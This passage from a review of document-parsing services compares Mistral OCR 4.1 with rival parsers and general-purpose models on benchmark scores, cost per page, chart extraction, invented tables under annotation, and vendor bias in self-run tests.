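| Forms | 75.2 | 81.2 | 76.3 |
| **Overall** | **67.8** | **84.6** | **66.1** |
| **Mean without charts** | **81.2** | **86.9** | **79.1** |

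In its default mode, OCR 4.1 returns charts as pictures and extracts almost none of their data. Charts count for a sixth of the overall score, so this lowers the model's total by more than 13 points. Without charts, it would rise from 17th to 13th. Leaving them out is reasonable for a company that processes invoices and contracts, but not for one that processes annual reports.

LlamaParse's cheapest mode costs the same $0.004 a page and is still almost six points ahead without charts. LlamaIndex makes that product, so its competitors are a better guide:

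| Parser | Overall | Without charts | Cost per page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reducto (r-1-mini) | 71.6 | 85.7 | $0.001 |
| Datalab (Balanced) | 81.1 | 83.7 | $0.004 |
| Datalab (Fast) | 78.3 | 81.7 | $0.004 |
| OCR 4.1 | 67.8 | 81.2 | $0.004 |
| Databricks AI Parse | 76.9 | 79.5 | $0.004 |
| Azure (layout) | 66.1 | 79.1 | $0.010 |

Differences of about a point in this table mean little. Doulcet and colleagues calculated margins of error and found no clear difference within seven of the 18 pairs of neighboring parsers in their overall ranking. But OCR 4.1 is not outstanding for its price. Reducto's small model costs a quarter as much and scores more than four points higher when charts are excluded.

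OCR 4.1's score of 81.8 for locating content is the best outside evidence so far on OCR 4's main new feature. Twelve of the 19 configurations scored higher, so the boxes are usable but not a reason to choose OCR 4.1 over most other commercial parsers. The score doesn't measure how accurately the model labels the thirteen block types, because the test doesn't penalize a wrong label on a correct box.

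OCR 4.1 was particularly weak on dense tables, which have many cells, scoring 64.0 compared with 84.5 for LlamaParse. It scored 88.4 on financial tables and 77.1 on tables with complex headers, where it beat LlamaParse's cheapest mode by almost four points.

It also scored only 25.3 on crossed-out text, compared with 94.5 for LlamaParse's best mode and 95.5 for Reducto's r-1 model. In a draft contract, a line through a clause usually means someone has deleted it, so a parser that drops the line makes the clause look as if it still applies. Doulcet and colleagues class this as a critical error. The low score barely affects the formatting score of 82.0, because crossed-out text counts for only a sixteenth of it, but the error is a serious problem for law firms, one of the groups to which Mistral recommends OCR 4.

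### Annotation and the invented table

Customers who want the data from a chart can turn on annotation, which sends the pictures OCR 4.1 extracts to a second model. Doulcet and colleagues also tested OCR 4.1 with annotation on, at $0.005 a page. The chart score rose from 1.2 to 29.8 and the overall score from 67.8 to 72.5, which moved OCR 4.1 to 13th place.

But the number of critical errors per page rose from 2.02 to 7.13, while the other five category scores hardly changed. No other parser or general-purpose model with an error count averaged more than three critical errors per page. If almost all the additional errors were on the 568 chart pages, those pages would average more than 20 additional errors each.

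OCR 4.1 can score higher with annotation and still make many more errors, because its default mode leaves out chart data. A parser that returns no chart data scores almost nothing on charts, but it doesn't mislead anyone about the values. With annotation, OCR 4.1 gets credit for the values it reads correctly, but each wrong value can count as an error. The lower-scoring output may be safer for an investor or an auditor, because a missing chart is easier to notice than a wrong value.

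Annotation also needs instructions from the customer, so a better schema than LlamaIndex's might produce fewer errors. An earlier LlamaIndex result suggests the setup matters. OCR 4.1 scored 0.40 for charts on the original ParseBench, which it could hardly have done by returning only pictures. Rangapur and colleagues don't say which mode they used. They may have used annotation, or the older checks may have been easier to pass.

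The most striking single error was on a page of ordinary text, where the output with annotation on included a table of percentages that was not in the document. On the older ParseBench measure, this output scored 98.6 out of 100, the same as a correct output from LlamaParse. Under the new scoring, it scored 58.7 and LlamaParse's output scored 100.

LlamaIndex chose this page to show the strength of its new scoring and the accuracy of its own product, so it isn't a typical example. The text scores suggest, roughly, that such invented tables are rare. Turning on annotation lowered OCR 4.1's text score by 0.6 points across 508 pages, about as much as seven pages with an error this large would. But an invented table is hard to catch because it looks like any other table. Mistral's word-level confidence scores may not help, since the second model may have written the table.

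In Mistral's launch post, Aidan Donohue claimed that OCR 4 matched more expensive parsers on financial documents full of charts. That could be true despite the chart results, because the answers to Donohue's questions may have been in the text and tables, or Rogo may have passed the chart pictures to another model. So buyers can't infer from the claim that OCR 4 turns charts into numbers by default.

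### Open-weight and general-purpose models

Doulcet and colleagues ranked open-weight and general-purpose models separately, because they ran them differently. The general-purpose models all got the same instructions from LlamaIndex, while each open-weight model used its own. With that caution, the scores are still informative:

| Model | Text | Tables | Locating content | Charts | Overall | Without charts | Cost per page |
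|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 92.7 | 94.1 | 86.2 | 74.1 | 85.7 | 88.0 | $0.065 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 89.7 | 92.8 | 88.1 | 68.2 | 84.2 | 87.4 | $0.027 |
| Infinity-Parser2-Pro | 85.6 | 86.2 | 82.4 | 55.6 | 77.1 | 81.4 | Not measured |
| LightOnOCR-3-4B | 84.1 | 78.2 | 80.5 | 62.9 | 77.0 | 79.9 | Not measured |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 89.2 | 83.4 | 73.0 | 12.1 | 70.1 | 81.7 | $0.002 |
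| OCR 4.1 | 85.1 | 81.8 | 81.8 | 1.2 | 67.8 | 81.2 | $0.004 |

The best open-weight model, Infinity-Parser2-Pro, scores nine points higher than OCR 4.1 overall, but almost all of that lead comes from charts. With charts excluded, the two are level and LightOnOCR-3-4B is slightly behind. A company that wants to run a parser on its own machines can therefore download a free model with roughly the same quality outside charts, and that model will also extract a fair amount of chart data.

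In Pulse's June test, OCR 4 beat the leading general-purpose models on tables. In November, newer general-purpose models were well ahead, with Claude Opus 5.5 scoring 94.1 and OCR 4.1 scoring 81.8, though Claude Opus 5.5 costs about 16 times as much per page. The June and November tests differ, so the size of the change is uncertain.

Cheap general-purpose models are a bigger threat to Mistral. Claude Haiku 5.5 read text and tables better than OCR 4.1 at half the price, but OCR 4.1 led by almost nine points in locating content. A company that only wants searchable text therefore has less reason to pay for a specialized parser than one that has to highlight the source of each answer.

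### Every seller comes first in its own test

Mistral's launch post, *OCR 4*, ranks OCR 4 first. Pulse's test put Pulse Ultra 2 first, and LlamaIndex's tests put OCRia-1 first in October and LlamaParse first in November. Pulse Ultra 2 beat LlamaParse (Agentic) by almost 14 points in Pulse's results but lost to it by five in LlamaIndex's.

| Parser | Tables, tested by Pulse | Tables, tested by LlamaIndex |
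|---|---|---|
| Pulse Ultra 2 | 93.5 | 84.7 |
| Mistral OCR 4 / 4.1 | 86.2 | 81.8 |
| LlamaParse (Agentic) | 79.8 | 89.9 |

A company can have an advantage on its own benchmark without cheating. It tends to build the benchmark from the kinds of documents its customers send, which its engineers have also worked on most. It decides which errors matter, and it probably cares about the same errors when it develops its product. It may also know the best settings only for its own product, as in Mistral's comparison. Publishing the tables and scoring code, as Pulse does, lets others check the arithmetic but doesn't remove these advantages.

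Such tests are more useful for comparing products that the tester doesn't sell. LlamaIndex has no obvious reason to favor Pulse over Mistral, and it too found Pulse ahead on tables, by about three points. It doesn't sell OCR 4.1 or Azure's parser either, and in its November test OCR 4.1 scored about four to five points higher than Azure on text and tables and slightly lower on forms and locating content, at 40% of the price. That is reasonably good evidence for a company choosing between those two.

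### Tests by people with nothing to sell

No one without a competing product appears to have published a large test of OCR 4 or OCR 4.1. The closest is *Lot Machine* (2026), an August study of software that extracts individual lots from auction catalogs. It compared Mistral's OCR with several general-purpose models and recommended Mistral's, as "highly accurate and cost-effective", to institutions that can pay for an online service and whose data isn't sensitive.

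The researchers recommended Mistral's model partly for its speed. Gemma4-31B, an open-weight model from Google, took 159 seconds a page, which they considered impractical for large collections. A compressed model run on their own hardware took 68 seconds, about twice as long as Mistral's, and was less accurate than the models they used online. The recommendation is encouraging because the researchers don't seem to have a product in the comparison. But they call the model only "Mistral-OCR", so it may be an earlier version. They also show a page on which it failed, and auction catalogs are a narrow kind of document.

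Individual users have no product to promote either, but their tests are tiny. In the Hacker News thread that spelk started in August, one user tried OCR 4.1 on a scan from a scholarly book with Fraktur type, which they run through each new release. The user found OpenAI's "pro" models far better at reading it, and thought this unsurprising given their higher price. Even the best models, the user added, still read such intricate pages poorly.
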